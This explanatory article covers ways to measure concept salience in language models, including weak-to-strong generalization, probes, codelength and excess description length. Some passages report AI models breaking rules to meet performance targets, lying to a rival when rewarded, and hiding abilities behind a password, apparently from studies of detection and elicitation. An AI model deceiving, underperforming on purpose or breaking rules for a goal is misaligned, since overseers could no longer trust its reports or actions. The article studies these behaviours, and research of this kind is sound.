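# Measuring how salient a concept is inside a pretrained language model

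## What it means for a concept to be salient in a language model

A large language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. This training alone teaches it many concepts that nobody labelled, such as whether a statement is true, a comment is abusive, or a sum is right. Developers then train the model further, usually with human labels, so that its behavior follows the concepts they care about. Researchers call a concept salient when it needs very little of this further training because the model already uses or reveals it readily. The term is common in AI alignment research but has no agreed definition.

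Salience matters largely because of a conjecture in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that situation, the OpenAI team had small models label data and trained much larger models on the labels. The larger models consistently became more accurate than the small models that produced the labels. The team suggested that a strong model already represents the task well, so the labels only have to indicate which task is meant. On this view, weak supervision works when the task is "salient" to the strong model.

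Burns and colleagues tried several ways to make salience concrete, including prompts, simple classifiers on the model's internals, and extra training on unlabelled text, but they still listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among the problems for future work. A developer who could measure salience beforehand would know which concepts are safe to teach with weak labels. Without an independent measure, the conjecture is close to circular, since the only evidence that a concept was salient is that the weak labels worked.

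### Concepts, labels and the performance gap recovered

For measurement, a concept is a rule for labelling text. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, define a feature as a function that assigns each sentence a 1 if the feature holds and a 0 if it does not. Both "contains the word dog" and "is toxic" count as concepts under this definition. Two different rules can agree on every example in a dataset, and then the labels are not enough to determine which rule the labeller meant. A competing feature is a property that a method could use to label text instead of the desired concept.

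Researchers look for concepts in a model's output and in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. The simplest tool for finding concepts in activations is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict labels from the activations while the model stays fixed.

Golden labels are the labels that an experiment treats as correct, though they may be imperfect. For example, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote of four people as the golden labels for a dataset that compares the helpfulness and harmlessness of two answers. Weak labels come from a supervisor less accurate than the model being trained. Burns and colleagues observed that a strong model trained on weak labels can become more accurate than their source, a result called weak-to-strong generalization.

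Their procedure has three steps. They fine-tune a small model on golden labels and have it label a fresh set of examples. They fine-tune a strong model on those weak labels. They then fine-tune another copy of the strong model on golden labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three resulting scores:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 75%, and the strong model trained on golden labels 80%. Training on weak labels recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the strong model trained on golden labels, so the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as golden ones. A strong model that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would score 0, and one that did worse than its supervisor would score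 below 0.

PGR is a ratio, so it becomes unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 79% and the ceiling is 80%, a one-point rise in the student's accuracy can move the PGR from 0 to 1. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. It found a positive PGR on all 21 remaining datasets.

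EleutherAI also restated the conjecture more precisely. Weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own flawed rule than for the true concept, because the flawed rule fits them exactly. A strong model that still learns the true concept must have favored it before seeing any labels. Salience then works like a prior probability in Bayesian statistics, and the outcome depends on how salient the true concept is relative to the supervisor's errors.

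The concept a model favors may not be the one we want. EleutherAI notes that a model trained repeatedly on its own labels might drift to whatever function is most salient to it, whether or not that function is related to the task. Burns and colleagues similarly worry that future models will probably have salient representations of human behavior, which would make human mistakes easy to imitate. The small supervisor models in their experiments may have been harder to imitate, which would make their results too optimistic.

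### Three meanings of the word

Researchers studying how neural networks choose among features have struggled with the same definition. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) separates a feature's predictivity, or how closely it correlates with the label in the data, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract and use it. Predictivity has a formula, but the paper lists several competing proposals for measuring availability and the simplicity that supposedly produces it: how few linear pieces the decision boundary needs, how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature, or how well a linear probe can decode it before training.

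With pretrained language models, most uses of "salient" fall under one of three meanings:

- Readout: how cheaply someone can recover the concept's labels from the model. The cost may be the number of labelled examples that a probe needs, or the amount of fine-tuning, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) expresses in bits.
- Naming: whether the model applies the concept when a prompt asks for it in words.
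- Competition: whether the model follows this concept or another one when both fit the data.

Readout, naming and competition can give different results, as in this invented example. A researcher has 2,000 comments from a news site. A quarter are toxic and sexually explicit, a quarter only toxic, a quarter only explicit, and a quarter neither. For readout, the researcher counts how many labels a linear probe needs to reach 85% accuracy on each concept. For naming, the researcher asks the model directly whether a comment is toxic, or whether it is explicit. For competition, the researcher fine-tunes the model to sort comments into groups A and B, using only comments that have both properties or neither, and then tests it on the 1,000 comments that have just one.

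| Measurement (invented figures) | Toxicity | Sexual explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a probe needs for 85% accuracy | 200 | 40 |
| Accuracy when the prompt names the concept | 85% | 85% |
| Share of the 1,000 test comments sorted by this concept | 80% | 20% |

A statement that toxicity or explicitness is "more salient" is incomplete unless it specifies the measurement. Explicitness is easier to read out, perhaps because a few words are enough to identify it. The two concepts are equally salient when the prompt names them, but toxicity is much more salient when the model has to infer which one the labels mean.

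A similar competition between concepts has occurred with real comments of this kind. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that get labels from a base model without golden labels for the task. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The researchers suggest that toxicity is the more salient concept, but they inferred this from the results and did not measure salience beforehand.

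A larger set of contests supports the same conclusion. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 project that used an automated research system from Redwood Research, set 37 properties of text against each other in pairs, much like toxicity and explicitness above. It ran every contest with linear probes and again with full fine-tuning of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The two resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.63. Naming a property in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned model favor it more but had little effect on the probe. So competition alone gives different answers depending on how the experimenter trains the classifier. The project's author puts the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%.

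### Presence in the activations, and conduct

A concept can be present in a model's activations without being salient. Lovering and colleagues start from a puzzle about BERT, an early pretrained language model. After being fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT wrongly concluded that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy, so the fine-tuned model relied on word overlap even though the information needed to avoid the mistake was available.

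Wen and colleagues tested a still simpler concept. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the word "sun", counted that one as the better poem, and asked a base model with 70 billion parameters which was better. They used internal coherence maximization (ICM), a label-free method that searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. It did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues describe the preference as not "salient" to the model, which judges poems on grounds unrelated to the sun. A keyword search could find the word, and the model presumably could too if the prompt asked for it by name. ICM misses the concept only because it competes with every other notion of what makes a poem good.

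Safety traits, meaning concepts about acceptable conduct such as honesty or harmlessness, raise a further complication because a model may recognize a trait without acting on it. Researchers have found this gap both in models' behavior and inside the network. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) placed 12 models in 40 simulated jobs with performance targets that gave them an incentive to break rules. Eleven of the models broke rules in some runs. When each model later judged its own rule-breaking runs, seven of the eleven rated at least 82% of them unethical, including Grok 4.20, which rated 46 of its 49 unethical.

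The internal evidence comes from interventions on the network. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports separate directions in the activations for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing activations along the refusal direction tended to make a model decline a request without reversing its judgment of whether the request was harmful. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, which sharply reduced its compliance with harmful requests. The altered models could still recognize such requests and explain the risks.

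These studies mainly concern models already trained as assistants, and Orgad and colleagues found that harmful generation separates from ordinary abilities mostly in models with alignment training. It is unclear how far the results apply to base models, but they are reason enough to interpret salience scores narrowly. Most available measures test whether a model can sort examples by a trait. A high score for harmlessness therefore means that harmful text is easy to pick out, but it does not establish what the model will write.

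### What a useful measure has to do

To settle the conjecture, a measure would have to be specific to the concept, stable across prompts and layers, comparable between concepts, and able to predict the results obtained with weak labels. It should also work without golden labels where possible.

Specificity is hard to achieve because concepts often occur together. A probe meant to detect toxicity may instead detect swear words, in which case its score measures swearing rather than toxicity. One remedy is to test the probe on examples that contain only one of the two, such as toxic text without swear words. Another is to check which part of the activations contains the information. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) measures how much of a concept an experimenter can decode from a chosen part of the activation space, and how much remains decodable outside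 it. Using gender and profession in BERT, the paper shows that the part that represents a concept may not be unique, so a successful probe does not establish that the model relies on the direction the probe found.

The evidence on stability is mixed. In the contests between 37 properties, the probe ranking carried over to four other models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. It varied more between layers of a single model. The difference between Spanish and English was a strong feature in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle ones, and was the strongest near the end. Measurements taken a few layers apart could therefore support quite different conclusions.

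Comparing concepts requires a common unit, and accuracy is a poor one. A classifier that scores 90% has learned a lot if half the examples are toxic, but if only a tenth are, it could get the same score by always answering "not toxic". A better candidate is codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit a set of labels using a predictor that learns as it goes. Codelength is shorter when the predictor is more accurate and learns faster, and *What they do when in doubt* (2020) points out that it allows a direct comparison between two candidate rules.

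However, measuring codelength requires labels for the concept, and this research is motivated by cases where nobody can supply correct ones. Burns and colleagues suggest some properties that a researcher might check without them. The right concept should sometimes contradict the weak labels, require little change to the model, and give answers that are consistent with one another. But a strong competing feature can pass the same checks. For example, a model that sorted political claims by party could also give consistent answers.

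The most important test of the conjecture is whether salience, measured before the model sees any weak labels, predicts what the model learns from them. Lovering and colleagues ran a similar test by computing the codelengths of a true feature and a misleading one, then varying how many training examples exposed the misleading one as unreliable. On artificial sequences, when the two codelengths were equal, the network learned to rely on the true feature even if only one in a thousand examples exposed the misleading one. When the true feature's codelength was about a thousand times longer, the network failed to do so even with a large share of such examples. Relative codelength also correlated with the outcome in pretrained language models. But the labels in these experiments were all correct. A weak supervisor makes errors, often on the hardest examples, so a measure that predicts which feature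 a model learns from correct labels could still fail with weak ones.

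## How many labels a probe needs

The usual way to measure readout is to count the labels a linear probe needs. Training a probe takes four steps.

1. The researcher runs the model on each labelled text and records the activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token (a word or part of a word).
2. The researcher reduces these to one list per text, a step known as pooling, for example by averaging over the tokens or keeping only the last token's numbers.
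3. An algorithm fits one weight for each number in the list, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for texts that have the concept and low for the others. In symbols, the probability that a text has the concept is σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Most researchers add regularization, a penalty on large weights that discourages the probe from fitting accidents of a small sample.
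4. The researcher scores the probe on texts that played no part in the fitting.

Most recent studies report the score as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Why final accuracy is a poor measure

A probe can succeed because the model represents the concept clearly, or because the probe itself learned the task from a large set of labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to tell how much the probe contributes. They trained probes on ELMo, an early pretrained language model, to tag each word with its part of speech. They then created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing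 each word and memorizing its tag.

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe is much worse at learning arbitrary labels, so its success is better evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

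Probes can also score well on untrained networks. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word-embedding layer with random ones. Probes on the random version still tagged 95.7% of words correctly, compared with 97.8% for the trained version. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a network's layers have learned grammar.

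Control tasks remain in use, but they need adapting for concepts like harmfulness. Random tags work for words because words recur. A whole text usually occurs only once, so memorizing its random label does not help with the next text. The control therefore has to attach labels to something that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used position in the chain of reasoning. Its probes predicted whether copying an internal state from the chain would recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. The researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

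*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that selectivity relies on the assumption that the model's activations hold no information about the control's random labels. But activations that identify a word also identify any label assigned to that word. In that paper, a new kind of probe appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although the other tests suggested the opposite.

### From the learning curve to codelength

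A better approach is to plot a learning curve, which shows the probe's score on new texts against the number of labels it was trained on. The simplest summary of the curve is the number of labels needed to reach a set score, such as 85% accuracy. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) defines this number formally as the size of the smallest training set for which the expected loss falls to a chosen tolerance, ε.

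The target has to be fixed in advance because learning curves can cross. Whitney and colleagues compared three ways of representing images of handwritten digits. Features from a network trained on the digits gave the lowest loss with 60 labelled images but the highest with 31,936, when features from a network trained on photographs gave the lowest. The curves for two concepts in a language model could cross in the same way, so the result of comparing them at a single training size may depend on the size chosen.

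Codelength summarizes the whole curve in one number. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of texts and the model's activations on them, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. Each yes-or-no label in the first block takes one bit, because the two sides have no shared labels to train a probe on. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retraining on all the labels sent so far before each new block.

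The cost of a label is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the current probe gave to the correct answer. A label that the probe expected with 90% confidence costs 0.15 bits. One it considered a coin toss costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave only a 10% chance costs 3.3 bits. The total, which Voita and Titov call the online codelength, is

codelength = (labels in the first block) + (sum of −log₂ p over all later labels)

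Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels for each of two concepts, half of them positive, sent in five blocks.

| Block | Labels | Concept A, bits per label | Concept A, bits | Concept B, bits per label | Concept B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.95 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
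| Total | 1,000 | | 265 | | 427.5 |

Both probes end at a loss of 0.2 bits per label, so comparing their final performance would show no difference. But the probe for A reaches that loss with 200 labels, while the probe for B needs between 200 and 500. A therefore has a shorter codelength, which makes it more salient by this measure.

In Voita and Titov's experiments, codelength distinguished real tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But its codelength was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, because it had to memorize the random tags word by word. When they repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Codelength also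 distinguished the trained network from the random one more clearly than accuracy did, at 192 kilobits against 294 for part-of-speech tags.

### Surplus description length

A drawback of codelength, which the example doesn't show, is that the relative difference between two concepts depends on the number of labels. If the researcher had 10,000 labels instead of 1,000, and both probes stayed at 0.2 bits per label, the extra 9,000 labels would add 1,800 bits to each total. The codelength would be 2,065 bits for concept A and 2,227.5 bits for B. B's codelength would then be only 8% longer than A's, down from 61%, although nothing about the model or the concepts had changed.

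Whitney and colleagues correct for this with surplus description length, which counts only the loss above the tolerance ε. If L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i labels, the surplus is the sum of L(i) − ε over every training size where L(i) exceeds ε. In the example, with ε = 0.2, the surplus is 40 + 15 + 10 = 65 bits for A and 40 + 37.5 + 60 + 90 = 227.5 bits for B. Further labels don't change either total. By this measure, B is 3.5 times as hard to learn as A.

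With a fixed tolerance ε, surplus description length also shows when there is too little data to compare representations, because it gives only a lower bound until the probe reaches ε. With 461 training examples, codelength ranked ELMo's embedding layer best for part-of-speech tagging, but with 474,838 it ranked that layer worst. Surplus description length gave only lower bounds on the smaller set, correctly indicating that it was too early to choose a layer.

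However, the surplus is infinite if the tolerance ε is lower than any probe can reach. A researcher could avoid choosing ε by subtracting the probe's own final loss instead, but a small remainder can then mean either that the concept was easy to learn or that the probe never learned it. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) splits codelength into the bits needed to encode the labels with the final probe and a remainder that reflects how hard the labels were to learn. The remainder was generally smallest for untrained networks, because the probe could learn almost nothing from them. The same ambiguity affects excess description length (EDL), a remainder of this kind that the next section applies to fine-tuning.

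### Learning curves for harm, honesty and lies

Recent studies of safety traits generally report AUROC at several training-set sizes instead of codelength. Most use models already trained as assistants, so their label counts are only indirect evidence about base models.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) has the most thorough comparison. It tested three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could plausibly injure a person, and whether a reply does what the user asked. The probes read layer 32 of Google's assistant model Gemma-3-27B-IT. Four other language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the labelled training conversations, and the test conversations came from 14 separate datasets. The table gives the average AUROC of probes trained on conversations that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote from a prompt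 describing the kinds of conversation in the test.

| Training examples | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

These curves resemble those for the invented concepts A and B. With 590 examples, the three concepts score about the same, and instruction following matches the highest score. With 80 examples, high-stakes situations and harmful replies score nearly as well as they ever will, while instruction following is far behind. Instruction following scored highest with DeepSeek's examples. With examples from the other three models, its probes reached final scores between 0.71 and 0.88. To compare all the curves on one scale, Checkervarty estimated how many examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual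 gain. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

Checkervarty's next experiment suggests that instruction following needs more labels mainly because its probes transfer less well between kinds of conversation, not because Gemma represents the concept less clearly. Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. Failing to follow an instruction, for example, could mean refusing without a reason or contradicting a document that the user supplied. When training and test examples came from the same kind, probes made half their gain with a median of 11 examples for instruction following and 7 for each of the other concepts. The concepts differed much more in how well probes transferred between kinds. Probes trained on a single kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 AUROC on the other kinds, compared with 0.86 for harmful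 replies and 0.80 for instruction following. This difference in transfer accounted for 79% of the gap in label needs between instruction following and the other two concepts.

A label count therefore depends on both how easily each kind of example can be read out of the model and how far the model represents the different kinds as one concept. Both could matter for weak labels, but a concept that looks hard to read out may be several easy ones with one name. The result is also limited to three concepts. Their order was the same on three smaller models, but the label counts changed. Probes for harmful replies stopped improving at 110 to 350 examples on Gemma but were still improving at 590 on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B.

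Truthfulness probes seem to need few labels from each dataset. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many datasets at once and found that 10 examples from each worked about as well as 800. Each probe still used more than 10 labels in total, and the variety of datasets may matter more than the number of examples from each.

For dishonesty probes, examples of lying are usually scarcer than honest examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, probed layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but sometimes answered falsely under pressure. With only 1 to 10 dishonest answers, training on all 340 honest answers, instead of only as many as there were dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.055.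 With 50 to 150 dishonest answers, the gain shrank to 0.007. A result from ten positive labels and hundreds of negatives is therefore not comparable to a result from ten labels in total. In a parallel test on spam, larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though the trend was uneven.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training data, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the detectors saw the exchange without that prompt. The detectors were small neural networks and not strictly linear. Using only the hidden layer nearest the output, they reached an average AUROC of 0.92 with 100 labelled exchanges and 0.98 with 3,000.

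Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors without access to hidden layers, a comparison that most probing studies need. With 3,000 exchanges, these detectors reached 0.90, slightly less than a detector that read one hidden layer reached with 100. Access to that layer therefore helped more than a thirtyfold increase in labels. But detectors using only the reply's text reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. A high score on Gemma is therefore weaker evidence that lying is salient inside the model than a high score on Mistral, because a classifier can detect much of the lying on Gemma from the text alone.

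### How the probe changes the count

The number of labels depends on the probe as well as the concept. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of pooling activations across tokens in layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. A simple average worked best on small training sets. Probes that learned which tokens to emphasize did better overall, but only above a minimum amount of data. Probes that read only the last token consistently did badly.

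*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found nearly the opposite. Tillman and Mossing probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, positive sentiment and correct answers, and averaging the activations (after scaling each to the same length) did much worse than using only the last token's activation. The two studies differ in models, concepts and details of the averaging, so neither result settles which method is right. But they show that the number of labels needed with one pooling method is not comparable with the number needed with another.

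Tillman and Mossing also tried adding a question to each text, such as whether the passage contained violence, before reading the activations. Probes then needed fewer labels, which is useful for building a monitor. But if a concept needs 50 labels with such a question and 500 without it, the lower count partly measures how well the model responds to the concept's name.

In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) found that the best probe varied with both the task and the model across 28 language tasks. A linear probe was too simple for some tasks and complex enough to overfit on others. They dispute the assumption that linear probes measure how easy information is to extract, which is part of why linear probes are popular. They recommend choosing a probe separately for each task and model, using a statistical criterion that rewards a good fit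 and penalizes complexity.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a practical version of that approach. They assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets and trained five families of probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. At each size, they used held-out examples to choose the best family for each dataset. They aimed to evaluate one type of probe, but the same design would suit a large comparison of salience because it uses the same layer, training sizes and choice of probes for every concept. The disadvantage is that the held-out examples also need labels, which should be included in the count.

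Regularization can matter even when it doesn't change a probe's score on held-out examples. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) trained probes to recognize harmful requests. With 100 examples of each class, every strength of regularization reached an AUROC of about 1 on held-out examples from the same data. But the strongest setting produced a different probe, whose direction ran from the average harmless example to the average harmful one. On a broader evaluation with 2,000 training examples, that direction scored 0.741 and a learned direction scored 0.806. If a probe's AUROC reaches 1 after 100 labels, the test may just be too easy to distinguish it from other probes.

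### Which concept the probe has learned

A probe may reach its target with few labels by using a competing feature. Researchers can test directly for a competing feature they suspect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested whether the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct at the end of a programming task predict whether the code it is about to write will be correct. A probe for this capability trait scored 0.881 across 444 tasks. Longer tasks may be harder, so the probe could have been relying on length, which scored 0.657 on its own. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation, the probe still scored 0.842, so length was not the main explanation. The test does not rule out other signs of difficulty, such as an unfamiliar topic.

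Sometimes the training data make it impossible to separate the concept from its competitor. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a Gemma-2-9B model in a game where it held a secret bit, 0 or 1, and was rewarded for telling the truth to an ally and giving the opposite answer to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same. A probe trained to find the true bit using only those conversations was almost perfectly wrong in conversations with rivals, with an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

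The second result shows that probes could still read the truth from the model when it lied, although those probes also had about twice as many labels. The first result therefore does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. In the ally conversations, truth and the required answer have identical labels, so they have identical learning curves and codelengths. No way of counting labels could have revealed the ambiguity from those conversations alone.

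Good performance on held-out examples does not help either if those examples share the ambiguity. In an instructed version of the game on Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Lie detectors show a milder form of the problem. With the most data and full access to the model, Goyal and colleagues' detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other types, such as falsely denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. With more labels, performance on other types usually held steady up to about 560 exchanges and then fell, while performance on the original type kept rising. A learning curve measured only on the original type would miss this decline, and the concept would seem to become steadily clearer.

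How the training examples vary seems to matter more than how much they vary. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained deception probes for Gemma 2 9B on different subjects and sentence structures, but these differences explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance. Changing the situation in which the model lies, as Goyal and colleagues did, had a much larger effect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published probes for truth, lies and deception, and found that they differed mainly in what their training data contained. One used a single pair of examples, the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?". It is far from obvious that those two answers define deception, so the low label count alone doesn't show that deception is among the most salient concepts measured.

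A label count is therefore credible only if the probe is tested on examples where the concept and its likely competitors give different labels. A later section examines whether codelength predicts what a fine-tuned model relies on.

### The need for correct labels

All these measures require golden labels, which for safety traits often come from other language models. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how high the stakes were from 1 to 10, and discarded texts rated 4 to 7. Checkervarty reused some of those labels, and for harmful replies and instruction following kept only examples where two automated judgments agreed with the intended label. People checked samples in both studies. Filtering out examples in these ways makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases, so it probably lowers the number of labels a probe appears to need.

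Errors in the labels have the opposite effect, and it can be large. If one label in ten is wrong at random, even a probe that predicted the true concept perfectly from the start would need about 0.47 bits per label, because it could not predict which labels were wrong. For 1,000 labels that is 469 bits, more than the 427.5 bits for concept B in the example above. If people disagree about harmfulness more often than about arithmetic, harmfulness will have a longer codelength, however clearly the model represents it. Comparing safety and capability traits fairly would require estimating the error rate in each set of labels.

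To study the effect of label errors, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels at random while keeping the test labels correct. Random errors are a relatively mild test because they give the probe no alternative rule to learn. A weak supervisor's errors may follow a rule, and a learning curve scored against the supervisor's labels would then measure how salient that rule is.

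## How little fine-tuning brings a concept out

Fine-tuning continues the model's training, usually on labelled examples, and adjusts some or all of its weights, whereas a linear probe leaves the model unchanged. The amount of fine-tuning a concept needs is another measure of readout. A little should be enough if the model already has the concept, because the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities the task calls for. Building a concept the model lacks should take much more. Researchers call the first case eliciting an ability and the second teaching one.

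Testing a model before fine-tuning can't distinguish a latent ability from a missing one, because both can produce the same wrong answers. *The Elicitation Game* demonstrated this with models deliberately trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Better prompts recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning recovered it from the models where it was best hidden. A model that fails under every prompt may therefore need only a short training run to succeed.

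Researchers have measured how much fine-tuning it takes to bring out a concept using bits of information, the number of trained weights, and the length of the program that adapts the model.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits by applying codelength to fine-tuning. The sender and the receiver train identical copies of the model itself instead of a probe, and update them after every label or batch. Excess description length (EDL) is the codelength minus what the final model would need for the same number of new labels:

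EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on label i just before it trains on that label, n is the number of labels, and L is the final model's average loss on test examples. Training can continue for several more passes over the data without sending any more information, because the receiver already has the labels.

The two invented concepts in the previous section had codelengths of 265 and 427.5 bits, with 1,000 labels and a final loss of 0.2 bits per label. At that loss, 1,000 labels take 200 bits, so the EDL is 265 − 200 = 65 bits for concept A and 427.5 − 200 = 227.5 bits for concept B. These equal the surplus description lengths worked out earlier because the tolerance there was also 0.2 bits. Computing surplus description length requires choosing a tolerance or knowing the best achievable loss, while computing EDL requires only the training log and a test set.

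The subtraction also helps with unreliable labels. If a random tenth of the labels are wrong in both the training and test data, the errors add about the same amount to both terms and largely cancel. EDL should therefore compare concepts more fairly than codelength does when people disagree about one concept more than another, although errors may still slow learning.

However, small errors in L matter because the formula multiplies them by n. If the final loss measured on the test set is 0.22 instead of 0.20, A's EDL falls from 65 bits to 45.

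### What the bits measure

Donoway and colleagues use simple cases to explain what EDL measures. In one, the labels are random, so the training set doesn't help predict the test set. If the model's loss stays at 1 bit per label throughout, the codelength for 1,000 training labels is 1,000 bits. The final model would also need 1,000 bits to encode 1,000 test labels, so the EDL is zero, however thoroughly the model memorizes its training data. A clearly positive EDL therefore indicates that the model learned something that applies to new examples. A low EDL is ambiguous, like the remainders in the previous section, but the final loss shows whether the model knows the concept.

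In another case, a single example can be enough. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely and is trained on a question to which each rule gives a different answer. The model assigns the correct answer a probability of 1/8, so the loss is 3 bits. Learning this answer eliminates the other seven rules, and the model makes no mistakes afterwards. The EDL is only 3 bits, but the improvement applies to every future question. With yes-or-no labels, an example that splits the rules evenly eliminates only half of them, so the model would need three such examples, each with a loss of 1 bit.

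This case gives a precise meaning to EleutherAI's suggestion that salience works like a prior probability. For an ideal Bayesian learner choosing among fixed rules, encoding all the labels takes at most −log₂ p bits, where p is the prior probability of the true rule. That is at most 1 bit if the prior is one half, and about 10 bits if it is one in a thousand. Neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, so their EDL also reflects how efficiently the training method uses each label.

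Teaching is different because the model may have to acquire many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose a task consists of K facts, each of which the model learns from one example, and each fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up again. If examples arrive at random, the expected EDL after n labels is approximately

K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

The table compares a task of 100 facts worth 1 bit each with the eight-rule task, where the first example settles everything.

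| Training labels | Choosing among 8 rules: EDL in bits | Per label | Learning 100 facts: EDL in bits | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 26 | 0.26 |
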